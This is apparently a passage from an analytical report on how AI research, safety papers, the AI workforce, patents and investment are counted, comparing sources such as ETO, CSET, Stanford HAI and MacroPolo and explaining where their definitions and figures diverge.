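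These shares look much higher than ETO's 2 percent mainly because they are from later years. ETO's figure is an average over six years that ended just before the number of safety papers jumped. In Silva's data, 320 of the 34,617 conference papers from 2020 through 2023 were about safety, or 0.9 percent, less than half of ETO's figure. The number of safety papers then rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

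The definitions differ too. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety research, and put fairness under ethics and the robustness of narrower systems under reliability. ETO includes all of these under safety. Adding just the fairness papers to Silva's safety papers would raise the six-year share from 3.1 to 5.7 percent.

The other large difference between the counts is the denominator. ETO compares safety papers with all AI research in English, about a tenth of which applies AI to medicine. A hospital team that trains a model to find tumors adds to ETO's total but rarely submits to NeurIPS. ETO's figure of nearly 200,000 AI papers in medicine implies about 2 million AI papers for 2019 to 2024, which would make safety just under 3 percent of the current total. The share may have risen from 2 percent, but both figures are too rough to be sure.

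*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, using keywords and then a language model, and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked at generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, and included research on reliability.

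| Count | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Clusters that were mostly about AI, before August 2021 | 15,197 | 0.8% |
| ETO | AI papers in English, 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 2% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 3,483, including mixed papers | 3.4% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from eleven institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

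The two conference counts agree less than they seem to. Roytburg and Miller's safety category includes explainability and robustness work that Silva left out, which raises their share of safety papers. Their data also end before the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, when safety papers were most common, which lowers it.

Growth rates are just as sensitive. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted papers at leading conferences on "responsible AI", which covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. It found 992 in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 29 percent. Over the same period, Silva's count of safety papers more than tripled.

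Silva's own totals depend on a second test of whether safety was a main purpose of a paper or a side note. This test cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. A second language model's decisions matched the first's 85 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could have come from chance, since most papers passed. Where the two differed, a human reviewer agreed with the first model in 29 of 34 cases. The exact share of safety papers is therefore uncertain, but the steep rise appears with or without the second test.

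Silva mainly argues that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out racial harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because fairness papers were put in another category. But Silva also checked the wording of 254 papers on race, regardless of category, and only 3 described racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others were about safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. Those would probably count as safety research under ETO's definition.

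People who worry most about catastrophe may also find the totals unsatisfying. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 percent of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrusted AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The number of safety papers could triple with almost no new work on the subject a particular policymaker cares about.

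### Quality, progress and unpublished work

Every paper adds one to these totals, whether it solves a problem or makes a small change to an old method. Citations help a little. ETO found that safety papers from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI papers in general. That suggests other researchers pay attention to the field, but they also cite papers to criticize them, and a fast-growing field produces many new papers that cite earlier ones.

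Paper counts are even less useful for measuring progress. The robustness clusters in the 2022 study grew from almost no papers before 2014 to more than 6,000, but those numbers don't show whether AI systems became harder to fool, which requires testing the systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes one set of tests in which several leading models earned good safety ratings in normal use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately attacked it. According to the same report, no standardized data exist for tracking progress on fairness, privacy or explainability, so for much of what ETO counts as safety research, paper counts can't yet be compared with measured progress. A later section of this report discusses whether methods that work today will still work on future systems.

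Paper counts can also understate the safety research done inside AI companies. In the Almanac's list of the ten companies with the most safety papers, Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, appears with 93, but OpenAI and Anthropic are absent. Both companies study safety, but they publish few papers by the standards of a large corporation or university. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) found only 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined between January 2022 and July 2024.

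Those few papers can matter a great deal. Strauss and colleagues found that each of these three companies had far more citations for its safety and reliability work than any of the six universities in their study. A paper count doesn't show this because it gives every paper equal weight, and it also misses some papers. OpenAlex, one of the sources for CSET's corpus, contained no Anthropic papers when Strauss and colleagues searched it, and it omits work that companies post only on their own websites. The researchers collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from those websites instead, but left out system cards, which describe new models and the safety tests companies ran on them.

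Some research never becomes public, and AI companies have been disclosing less about their models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates these companies on how much they reveal, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If companies also withhold more of their safety research, paper counts will miss more of it.

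## What do job postings and career records show about AI talent?

Job postings show AI activity that is not captured by counts of published papers, because companies that publish little still advertise some of their jobs publicly. CSET uses postings to estimate how many AI workers US employers want and how many they already have. These estimates depend on who counts as an AI worker. CSET's current definition gives 519,000 in the United States today, while its old one gives nearly 28 million.

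### How an advertisement becomes a data point

CSET gets its postings from Lightcast, a labor market data company formerly called Burning Glass. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes how the company collects them. Its software copies advertisements from job boards and company websites, and has drawn on more than 220,000 sources. The same job often appears on several sites, so the software compares titles, employers and locations, and removes matches within 60 days as duplicates. This removes up to 80 percent of the postings it collects.

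The 60-day rule can overcount or undercount jobs. In Lightcast's example, one job that an employer advertises every day for a year counts as six postings. If an employer hires ten machine learning engineers in the same city in the same month, the rule may count only one posting.

Software then labels each posting with an occupation, an education level and an average of 13 skills. It uses the surrounding words to decide, for instance, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Every month Lightcast relabels its whole archive with the latest version of the software, so when it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could look for that skill in old postings too. This keeps the years comparable, but a count published in 2024 may not match the same search today.

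After all this, an analyst still has to decide which postings are AI jobs.

### CSET's earlier counts

*U.S. Demand for AI-Related Talent* (Toney and Flagg, 2020) used skill groups from Burning Glass to count AI-related job postings. The "core AI" group covered skills for creating AI, such as machine learning, and the "AI-adjacent" group covered skills for applying it, such as statistical software and test automation. Toney and Flagg counted broadly because they thought AI would need many testers, analysts and managers as well as researchers, and they wanted to know what education those people would need. About 80 percent of the postings asked for a bachelor's degree.

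The software of the time simply searched for skill names. It classed every job at the restaurant chain Panda Express as data science because Pandas is a programming tool for handling data. Toney and Flagg removed errors like this by hand, excluded unrelated occupations and reviewed the job titles, but they did not publish precision or recall figures.

They counted roughly 3 million AI-related postings in 2019 out of 34 million, or 9 percent, but their conclusion puts the share at "roughly one percent", which seems to describe core AI alone. Their figures for master's degrees and PhDs imply 230,000 to 320,000 core AI postings, or 0.7 to 0.9 percent of the total. They also wrote that AI-related postings had almost tripled annually since 2010. That can't be right, because it would mean there were only about 150 in 2010.

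In 2021 CSET switched to picking the occupations involved in developing AI and counting everyone in them. This made it easy to use government data on pay and education, but it also counted people whose work had nothing to do with AI. By this method, 80 million job postings from January 2010 to February 2026 count as AI jobs.

### The current method

In April 2026 CSET narrowed its definition to AI development jobs, meaning roles that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. A project manager on a team that builds AI counts, but a cloud database administrator does not. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, explain how CSET finds these jobs:

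1. Experts read 1,023 postings and labeled 230 of them as AI development.
2. As with the AI safety classifier, the team used rough rules, more than 60 of them, to give provisional labels to 50,000 postings. Some rules looked for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines", and others asked a language model about the main duties of the job.
3. The team trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on all 484.6 million US postings in the data.

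CSET's definition requires a role both to need specialized AI skills and to contribute directly to development, but the experts' labeling guide includes any role that contributes directly, even if it needs no technical AI skills.

To test the classifier, the team labeled another 108 postings by hand. The published scores imply that it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63 postings. That is a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.96. (The table of results swaps the sizes of the two groups, and the headline score of 91.7 percent is the share of correct answers, although the text calls it something else. Neither slip changes the result.)

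The classifier flagged 331,445 postings in 2025, about 0.8 percent of the total. The correction formula from the first section lowers this to about 298,000. But precision was estimated from only 50 flagged postings, and its true value for postings like those in the test could be from about 0.74 to 0.93.

The bigger problem, which also affected the AI safety classifier, is that AI development jobs made up 42 percent of the test but less than 1 percent of real postings. In the test, the classifier wrongly flagged 11 percent of the other jobs. That rate must be lower in the full data, where it flags less than 1 percent of all postings. Most real postings are probably easy cases, such as nurses and truck drivers. Still, if it wrongly flagged just 0.4 percent of ordinary postings, about half of the 331,445 it flagged would be errors. CSET could estimate the share of errors by reading a few hundred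 of the flagged postings.

### From postings to workers

Postings show how many people employers want, so CSET needs another step to estimate how many they have. It takes the share of postings in each occupation that are for AI development, then multiplies by the number of people in that occupation:

AI workers in an occupation = people in the occupation × AI share of its postings

About 52 percent of data scientist postings are for AI development, so 1,000 data scientists would count as 520 AI workers. The share is 94 percent for machine learning engineers. The total across all occupations is 519,000 AI workers, or 0.3 percent of the US workforce.

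The counts of people come from online career profiles. According to Lightcast's *Profiles Methodology*, most of the profiles come from professional networking sites, but the company won't give a detailed list of its sources. It merges profiles that seem to belong to the same person and drops those from before 2018. People with no online profile aren't counted, but probably few AI engineers lack one.

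Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has directly tested, for AI jobs, whether postings and existing staff have the same mix. There is reason to doubt that they do. If companies already employ many data scientists who do ordinary business analysis, and most of their new openings are for AI, the method will count too many AI workers. The estimate also depends on which years of postings are used, which the brief doesn't specify. AI development made up 0.8 percent of postings in 2025 but only 0.3 percent since 2010, so using shares from the whole period would probably give a much lower total than using recent ones.

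PATHWISE, CSET's workforce tool, breaks the estimates down by state and metropolitan area. The Emerging Technology Observatory applies each occupation's national share to every area, assuming that a data scientist in Omaha is as likely to develop AI as one in San Francisco. The local estimates therefore probably understate how geographically concentrated the AI workforce is. The local figures for postings don't have this problem, because the classifier is applied to each posting.

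PATHWISE also counts graduates in the six fields of study most often linked to AI job postings. One of these fields is general business administration, so new business management graduates count toward the supply of AI talent even if they have never programmed. This could make a state with large business schools look much better prepared than it is.

### How much does the definition matter?

The most common alternative to CSET's method is to count any posting that names at least one AI skill. Galeano, Hodge and Ruder (2025) did this for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in *By Degree(s)*, using a list of 349 skills. Stanford HAI, which publishes similar figures every year, found 170,881 such postings in California in 2025, or 17.18 percent of the US total. That puts the US total at about 995,000, which is three times CSET's count for the same year, although both counts use data from the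 same supplier.

| What counts as an AI job | Period | US postings | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI occupations only (Lightcast) | Early 2026 | – | 0.3% |
| AI development (Rathinam and Kinoshita) | 2025 | 331,445 | 0.8% |
| One AI skill (Galeano and colleagues) | 2024 | 628,000 | 1.7% |
| One AI skill (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | ~995,000 | 2.6% |
| Core or adjacent skills (Toney and Flagg) | 2019 | 3 million | 9% |
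| CSET's old list of occupations | 2010 to early 2026 | 80 million | 17% |

The lowest share comes from Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, which points out that existing kinds of engineers build most AI agents, so searching for AI job titles misses those engineers. The 2.6 percent figure comes from Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The one-skill rule is useful for seeing how widely AI is spreading through the economy, but it's a poor measure of how many people build AI. The list of skills, which Lightcast updates every year, includes Microsoft Copilot, so an advertisement for an office assistant who can use it would count. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) notes that the rule also covers people who work on AI ethics and governance. Demand for AI workers rose under both of the newer rules,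 apart from a dip in 2023, so the difference between the 2019 figure of 9 percent and the 2025 figure of 0.8 percent doesn't mean that demand collapsed.

CSET's current definition is the best of these for a policymaker who wants to know whether the country has enough people to build AI systems, because it is meant to cover those people. The resulting count is still uncertain.

### Following researchers through their careers

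Career records cover people rather than jobs. The best-known use of them is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. It samples researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and records where each person earned an undergraduate degree, went to graduate school and now works. It uses the country of the undergraduate degree as a proxy for country of origin.

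The table combines figures from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Work at a US institution | 59% | 42% |
| Work at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Work outside their country of origin | 55% | 42% |

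The number of US-based researchers probably didn't fall, even though their share dropped sharply. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, US institutions had about a third more authors in 2022 than in 2019, and Chinese institutions had nearly five times as many. The conference had also become slightly less selective, accepting 26 percent of submissions, up from 22 percent.

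The rise in Chinese-trained researchers may have slowed since then. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites data from *The Economist* showing that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had started out in China. That is only three percentage points above MacroPolo's figure for 2022, although the two counts may define the group differently.

Sampling a conference again every few years misses researchers who leave a university for a company that publishes little, even if they are doing more important work than before. Sheehan, who also worked on the original tracker, and Zhuang avoided this problem by looking up the same people again. The 2019 sample included exactly 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

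This agrees well with CSET's earlier work. CSET collected career data on 2,000 recent graduates of US doctoral programs in AI. About 90 percent of the international graduates stayed in the country at first, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years, according to CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work*. For science and engineering as a whole, CSET found from a government survey that about 77 percent of more than 178,000 international PhD graduates were still in the United States in February 2017. The share was above 90 percent for Chinese graduates.

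These studies cover different people and years, so it is fairly safe to say that most foreign researchers who earn a PhD in the United States stay. But a five-year stay rate describes people who graduated at least five years ago, and it leaves out everyone who never came. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of 356 researchers credited on papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. The United States could lose ground if fewer of the best foreign students apply, even if it keeps all those it trains.

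### Why a few people can matter more than thousands of postings

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, was one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. His departure changes the 87 percent retention rate by only one percentage point.

Job postings are worse in this respect, because the most sought-after researchers rarely find jobs through advertisements. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who would join. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. Even if Meta had advertised all 11 positions, they would have made up about 0.003 percent of CSET's count for the year.

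A job posting doesn't show that anyone got the job. The Emerging Technology Observatory has no information on whether employers filled the positions in PATHWISE. CSET also warns of "ghost jobs" that employers never intend to fill, and of advertisements that list skills the work doesn't require. A fall in postings could mean that companies have found the people they wanted, or that AI now does some of the work.

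The OECD paper *How well do online job postings match national sources* compared Lightcast's postings with government vacancy figures for Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The match was considerably better by region than by occupation or industry, which is a problem for AI estimates because they rely heavily on occupation. The comparison also looked at the labor market as a whole, so it can't show how well Lightcast covers a small field like AI.

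CSET's estimates cover only the United States. Lightcast collects postings worldwide, and Stanford HAI uses LinkedIn profiles to track how AI workers move among 50 countries and territories, but mainland China isn't one of them. Data on conference authors is therefore better than postings or profiles for comparing the United States and China, even though it leaves out most of the workforce.

### Could this method count safety and governance staff?

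Paper counts miss unpublished research, and a count of the people who work on safety at each AI company would help fill that gap. Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt so far in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*. They took 4,457,851 US job postings from 2018 through 2023 that mentioned at least one of 72 AI-related skills and searched them for 30 ethics terms and 58 governance terms, some of which GPT-4 had suggested.

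The search found 388,107 postings with ethics terms and 367,439 with governance terms; 114,913 had both. The share of AI postings that listed such skills rose from about 6 percent in 2018 to about 10 percent in 2023. Wiese and colleagues conclude that US employers now advertise for more than 100,000 people a year with expertise in AI ethics or governance.

That figure is too high as a count of specialists. The ethics terms included "privacy" and "accountability", and the governance terms included "compliance" and "risk management". A bank's posting for a data scientist with risk management experience would count, even if the job dealt only with the risk of unpaid loans. This fits with finance and insurance having the highest share of these postings. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate specialists from people for whom ethics or governance is only a small part of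 the job.

Stanford HAI's figures suggest the difference could be large. In 2025, only 0.05 percent of US postings, or about 19,000, named a skill in Lightcast's own category for AI ethics, governance and regulation. That is less than a fifth of the other estimate, even though AI hiring had grown since 2023.

Outsiders can't check the search terms, because the contract with Lightcast prevents Wiese and colleagues from publishing the full list. The occupation tables for ethics and for governance list different jobs but give the same five percentages in the same order, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong.

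A better attempt would start with the employer, which Lightcast records. An analyst could pull every posting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and read the duties, as CSET's experts did for AI development. With a few thousand postings, people could check them all without a classifier. They would have to search carefully for Google DeepMind's, because Lightcast often files a subsidiary's postings under the parent company.

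Job postings would show whether a company was advertising more safety jobs than the year before, and what those jobs involved. They wouldn't show how many safety staff the company had. One advertisement for a research scientist may lead to several hires, some to work on safety and others to make models more capable. Companies also move people between teams without advertising. Career profiles would show some of those moves, but only if people update them and mention safety in their job descriptions.

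For a handful of companies, asking them directly would be more accurate. A regulator could require each to report how many people work mainly on safety, using a common definition, and then use job postings to check whether the answers were plausible.

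## What do patent and investment counts measure?

Patents show which inventions people thought worth protecting, and investment deals show which companies they thought worth funding. China had about six times as many newly granted AI patents as the United States in 2024, but private investors put 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2025.

CSET publishes both kinds of count in the Country Activity Tracker, a website launched in 2022 that compares countries' AI papers, patents and startup funding. The Emerging Technology Observatory says it updates the data at least once a quarter, although the tracker's front page lists the last update as December 11, 2025.

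### How the tracker counts patents

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from using an invention, typically for 20 years, in return for publishing a description of it. The inventor first files an application, which most patent offices keep confidential for 18 months. An examiner then grants or refuses the patent based on whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious.

The tracker's patent data come from The Lens, PATSTAT (the European Patent Office's worldwide database) and the analysis firm 1790 Analytics. They cover 52 patent offices, according to ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*. CSET and 1790 Analytics identify AI patents by keywords and by the classification codes that patent offices assign. Neither method works well alone, because the codes lag behind new technology and keywords bring in many patents on other subjects, according to *Owning the Intelligence* (2025),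 a study of AI patents worldwide.

The tracker counts patent families. A family is all the filings, in any country, that cover one invention. If a company applies for a patent on a robot hand in the United States, China and Japan, and gets all three, the three applications and three granted patents count as one family. In *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, Thomas and Murdick (2020) found 287,532 AI patent documents from January 2000 to March 2020, but only 155,770 families. Counting documents would have nearly doubled the total and favored countries whose inventors often file abroad.

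The tracker counts a patent family as granted once any office has granted any patent in it, and assigns it to the year of its first application. If a family with a first application in 2023 receives its first grant in 2026, the granted total for 2023 goes up. Granted totals for recent years are therefore lower than they will eventually be.

The tracker assigns each patent family to the place where the inventor filed first. About half of the applications at the US patent office come from abroad, but foreign inventors usually file at home first, so the tracker counts most of those inventions for their home countries. Thomas and Murdick checked this rule on 7,335 machine learning applications. The country of first filing matched the owner's country 85 percent of the time and the first inventor's country 81 percent of the time. Other rules can also misplace patents. Sorting by the owner's address,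 for instance, would credit the Cayman Islands with the patents that Alibaba holds through a company there.

The first-filing rule probably undercounts European countries' patents the most. If a German company files first with the European Patent Office, the patent is added to that office's total, not Germany's.

### The patent clusters

In July 2026 CSET released a dataset that sorts patents by subject, much as its research clusters sort papers. CSET grouped 130 million patents on all subjects into 70 million families, then divided those into 116,370 clusters averaging about 600 families each.

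The software links two patent families if one cites the other, if their titles and abstracts are similar, or if their classification codes have similar descriptions. It then runs the clustering algorithm five times. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, it keeps a link only if the two families are in the same cluster in at least two of the five runs. A final run on the remaining links produces the clusters. Unlike the research map, this process does not set aside recent documents when it draws cluster boundaries, so new kinds of invention have a better chance of getting their own cluster.

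The classification codes help because patents are hard to read. Inventors may describe their work vaguely or very broadly to keep competitors away from it and to win any later court case. An examiner's code gives the software a second source of information about what the invention is.

Users can browse the clusters in the Map of Patents, which covers 107 patent authorities, as ETO's *Chart the innovation landscape* explains. One of the questions the map is meant to answer is where companies are building AI into commercial products. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Patent Clusters* gives some examples:

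| Subject of the cluster | Share of patents about AI | Leading owners |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the genes of soybeans and other crops | Up to 5% | Two Chinese agricultural universities |
| Detecting and preventing falls | 10–25% | Philips, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Warning of leaks in oil and gas drilling | 25–50% | China National Petroleum Corporation, Sinopec |
| Analyzing images of lungs | 50–75% | Siemens, Northeastern University |
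| Computer hardware modeled on the brain | 75–100% | IBM, Qualcomm |

CSET also reports that 26.5 percent of all clusters contain at least one AI patent. That figure is much less useful than the examples, because a single mislabeled patent is enough for a cluster to be counted. The tracker has about 360,000 AI patent families. If 10 percent of them were mislabeled and the errors fell at random, about a quarter of the clusters would contain a mislabeled patent. Real errors are probably concentrated in subjects close to AI and so affect fewer clusters, but requiring a minimum share of AI patents would still be a better test. The map's subject filters use a minimum of 10 percent.

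### China and the United States on four measures

Stanford HAI uses PATSTAT to count AI patents and reports 131,121 grants worldwide in 2024. China had 74.2 percent of them and the United States 12.1 percent. (The report's text gives 15,290 American patents and its chart 15,920. The chart's number fits the 12.1 percent share, so the text has probably swapped two digits.)

The table compares these grants with two other figures from Stanford HAI and one from Thomas and Murdick.

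| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted in 2024 | 97,990 | 15,920 | China, 6.2 to 1 |
| The same, per 100,000 people | 7.0 | 4.7 | China, 1.5 to 1 |
| Share of citations to AI patents granted 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% | United States, 1.7 to 1 |
| AI applications filed abroad, 2000 to March 2020 | 5,237 | 34,713 | United States, 6.6 to 1 |

The last row counts inventions first filed in one of the two countries and later filed in another country. The same database held more Chinese patent families than American ones overall, but the United States leads when the count includes only inventions that people also tried to protect abroad.

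Filing patents abroad costs money, and few companies would pay to do it for a weak invention. The Emerging Technology Observatory therefore treats a high share of patent families filed in several countries as a sign of quality. But that share also reflects where companies want to do business. A Chinese company that sells only in China has little reason to patent in the United States, however good its invention is.

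The foreign filing figures are also old, and China was catching up. More than 80 percent of Chinese applications abroad dated from 2017 or later, compared with half of American ones, so the American lead in those years was at most about 4 to 1.

Citation counts are hard to compare across countries because inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, and older patents have had more time to collect citations. The American share of new AI patents peaked in 2015, so American patents tend to be older. Stanford HAI also tracked patents by years since publication, which controls for age. After ten years, 19 percent of American AI patents still had no citations, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones. Age therefore doesn't fully explain the American advantage in citations, and differences in citing habits may account for some of it.

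The grant count is the right measure of where most new AI patents come from, and the answer is clearly China. Citations and foreign filings are the better measures of whose inventions matter most. They favor the United States but are much less reliable than grant counts.

### Are patents a good sign of innovation?

Patents have some advantages as a measure. Unlike research budgets, they measure the output of research rather than the input. A patent also has to describe a technology, and a granted patent has passed an examination.

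Critics usually object to Chinese patent counts because companies in China could get government subsidies and tax breaks for filing, which gave them a reason to apply for patents on almost anything. An applicant in China also has three years to request an examination, and the application lapses if nobody requests one. A company could therefore add to the application count without having its invention examined.

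Good evidence supported this objection a few years ago. In 2017 the Chinese patent office granted only 26 percent of applications from Chinese residents, but 68 percent of those from foreigners. By 2019 it was granting about 45 percent of all applications it examined, close to the American rate. These figures cover all technologies. For AI, Thomas and Murdick suggested waiting to see how many recent Chinese applications became patents.

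Many of China's AI patent applications have since been granted. The country's share of newly granted AI patents rose from under 20 percent in 2015 to 74 percent in 2024, so applications that nobody followed up cannot explain its lead. "Utility models," a cheaper type of Chinese patent with a lighter examination, cannot explain it either. They cover only things with a physical shape, which rules out software, and they made up only about 3 percent of Chinese AI patents in 2020. Subsidies may still have encouraged inventors to patent small improvements, which would fit with the large share of Chinese patents that nobody cites.

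China also patents a lot of everything. Economists measure specialization by comparing a country's patents with the world's:

specialization in AI = AI share of the country's patents ÷ AI share of the world's patents

A result above 1 means the country concentrates on AI more than the world as a whole does. *Owning the Intelligence* found that Israel and Ireland specialize in AI by this measure but China does not. China nevertheless had 220,463 granted AI patents from 2010 through 2023, compared with 80,371 for the United States. China therefore leads in AI patents partly because it leads in patenting generally.

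A patent also does not mean that anyone is selling the invention. Universities and other educational bodies made up less than 3 percent of the patent owners in the same study but held more than 18 percent of the patents. Some of them license their inventions to companies, but patent counts do not show how many do.

Patent counts also depend on the law, so filings can rise or fall because a court has changed the rules. American law treats mathematical relationships and algorithms as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent. In 1998 a court decision opened the way for many patents on software and business methods, and applications jumped. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. An AI inventor now has to show more than an algorithm, such as a practical use. A scanner that finds tumors with a neural network is probably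 easier to patent than a better way of training neural networks, though the training method might matter more to the field.

A company with a better training method may not want a patent, because it would have to publish the method. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and companies that keep their code private have little reason to describe the same work in a patent. The United States has an eighth of new AI patents but produced 50 of the listed models, while China produced 30. Patent counts are therefore a poor guide to who builds the most advanced AI. They also leave out classified patents, so they are of little use for measuring secret military work.

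Finally, an American patent takes almost two years on average to go from application to grant, and a Chinese one can take more than four. Many of the patents granted in 2024 therefore cover work done before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Applications are published sooner, but one filed in the United States today would normally stay confidential until the middle of 2028.

### How the tracker counts investment

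The investment figures come from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding. They cover equity investment (money that buys a share of a company) in AI companies not listed on a stock exchange. CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, which described the method in 2022, includes venture capital, private equity and acquisitions, but not loans, grants or crowdfunding. Each company counts toward the country where it has its headquarters.

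In that version, a company counted as an AI company if it met any of three conditions:

- CSET's keyword search found AI terms in its business description.
- Crunchbase had tagged it as an AI company.
- A separate CSET database of companies listed it with at least one AI paper or patent.

ETO now uses two tests instead of three, but its approach is still deliberately broad. Once a company qualifies, everything it raises counts as AI investment. For example, the total includes all the money raised by a delivery company that uses AI to plan its routes, even if the company spends most of that money on vans.

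Companies often keep the size of a deal secret. The tracker gives one total for deals with disclosed amounts and another that adds estimates for the rest. CSET estimates each missing amount using the median of deals at a similar stage, in the same country and year. If three Indian startups announced early rounds of $2 million, $3 million and $40 million in 2024, and a fourth gave no amount, CSET would estimate the fourth at $3 million.

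The median is a sensible guess for one deal, because a single huge round does not distort it. It works less well for estimating a total. If three hidden deals were also worth $2 million, $3 million and $40 million, the estimate would be $9 million, but the actual total would be $45 million. But companies may be more likely to hide small rounds than large ones, which would make the estimate too high.

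Figures from Stanford HAI, which uses a different database called Quid, suggest that the missing amounts are a fairly small problem. Quid recorded 5,505 private AI investment deals in 2025, 324 of them without a published value. Stanford HAI's total of $344.7 billion appears to exclude those 324, because dividing it by the number of other deals gives exactly the published average of $66.5 million. If the 324 deals were of average size, they would add about $22 billion, or 6 percent, which is less than the $40 billion value of a single OpenAI funding round that year.

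Totals from the two databases are not directly comparable because the tracker's method includes acquisitions, while Stanford HAI reports them separately, at another $214 billion in 2025. This difference affects the totals far more than the treatment of hidden deals does. An acquisition pays the company's previous owners, so it may not add any money to AI research.

The tracker's figures on foreign investment need particular care because it credits the full value of a deal to every country with an investor in it. It does this because most deals have several investors, who rarely reveal how much each one paid. If a Japanese fund contributes $5 million to a $1 billion funding round for an American company, the full $1 billion appears as investment involving Japan. The tracker also classifies investment firms by where they are headquartered, so a San Francisco firm counts as American even if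 most of its money comes from China.

### What private-deal data leave out

The tracker's biggest omission is what large technology companies spend on themselves. It excludes all investment in publicly traded companies, so it misses the data centers that Microsoft or Amazon builds with its own money. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* put the 2025 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at nearly half a trillion dollars, over 40 percent more than all private investment in AI companies worldwide that year. Spending has grown since, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up plans for 2026 to as much as $828 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI.

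| Money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, worldwide | 2025 | $344.7 billion |
| – in the United States | 2025 | $285.9 billion |
| – in China | 2025 | $12.4 billion |
| Capital spending by five large US technology companies | 2025 | Nearly $500 billion |
| Planned capital spending by five large US technology companies | 2026 | Up to $828 billion |
| Chinese state guidance funds, money for AI companies | 2000–2023 | $184 billion |
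| US government contracts and grants for AI | 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total for AI spending. Capital spending also pays for Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, for example. AI startups rent much of their computing power from the same large companies, so some of the money invested in startups later helps pay for data centers and would be counted twice. Neither capital spending nor startup investment fully covers the cost of developing AI inside a large company, since capital spending leaves out researchers' salaries.

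Leaving out government money distorts the comparison with China the most. The Chinese state sets up investment funds, called guidance funds, to earn a return and support its industrial priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put $184 billion into AI companies from 2000 through 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private investment it counts for China from 2013 through 2025. On private investment alone, the United States leads over those 13 years by 5.7 to 1. Stanford HAI also reports $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants. Including that money and the guidance funds reduces the lead to about 2.5 to 1. This figure is rough because the periods don't match and some deals may be counted twice, but it is a better basis for comparing the two countries than the 23 to 1 ratio for private investment in 2025.

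Investment counts also leave out most military spending. Deal data include the roughly $5.3 billion that investors put into defense AI companies in 2025. But when an army pays its own engineers to build a targeting system, there is no deal to record. If it buys the system from a contractor, the payment is revenue rather than investment, so it isn't counted either.

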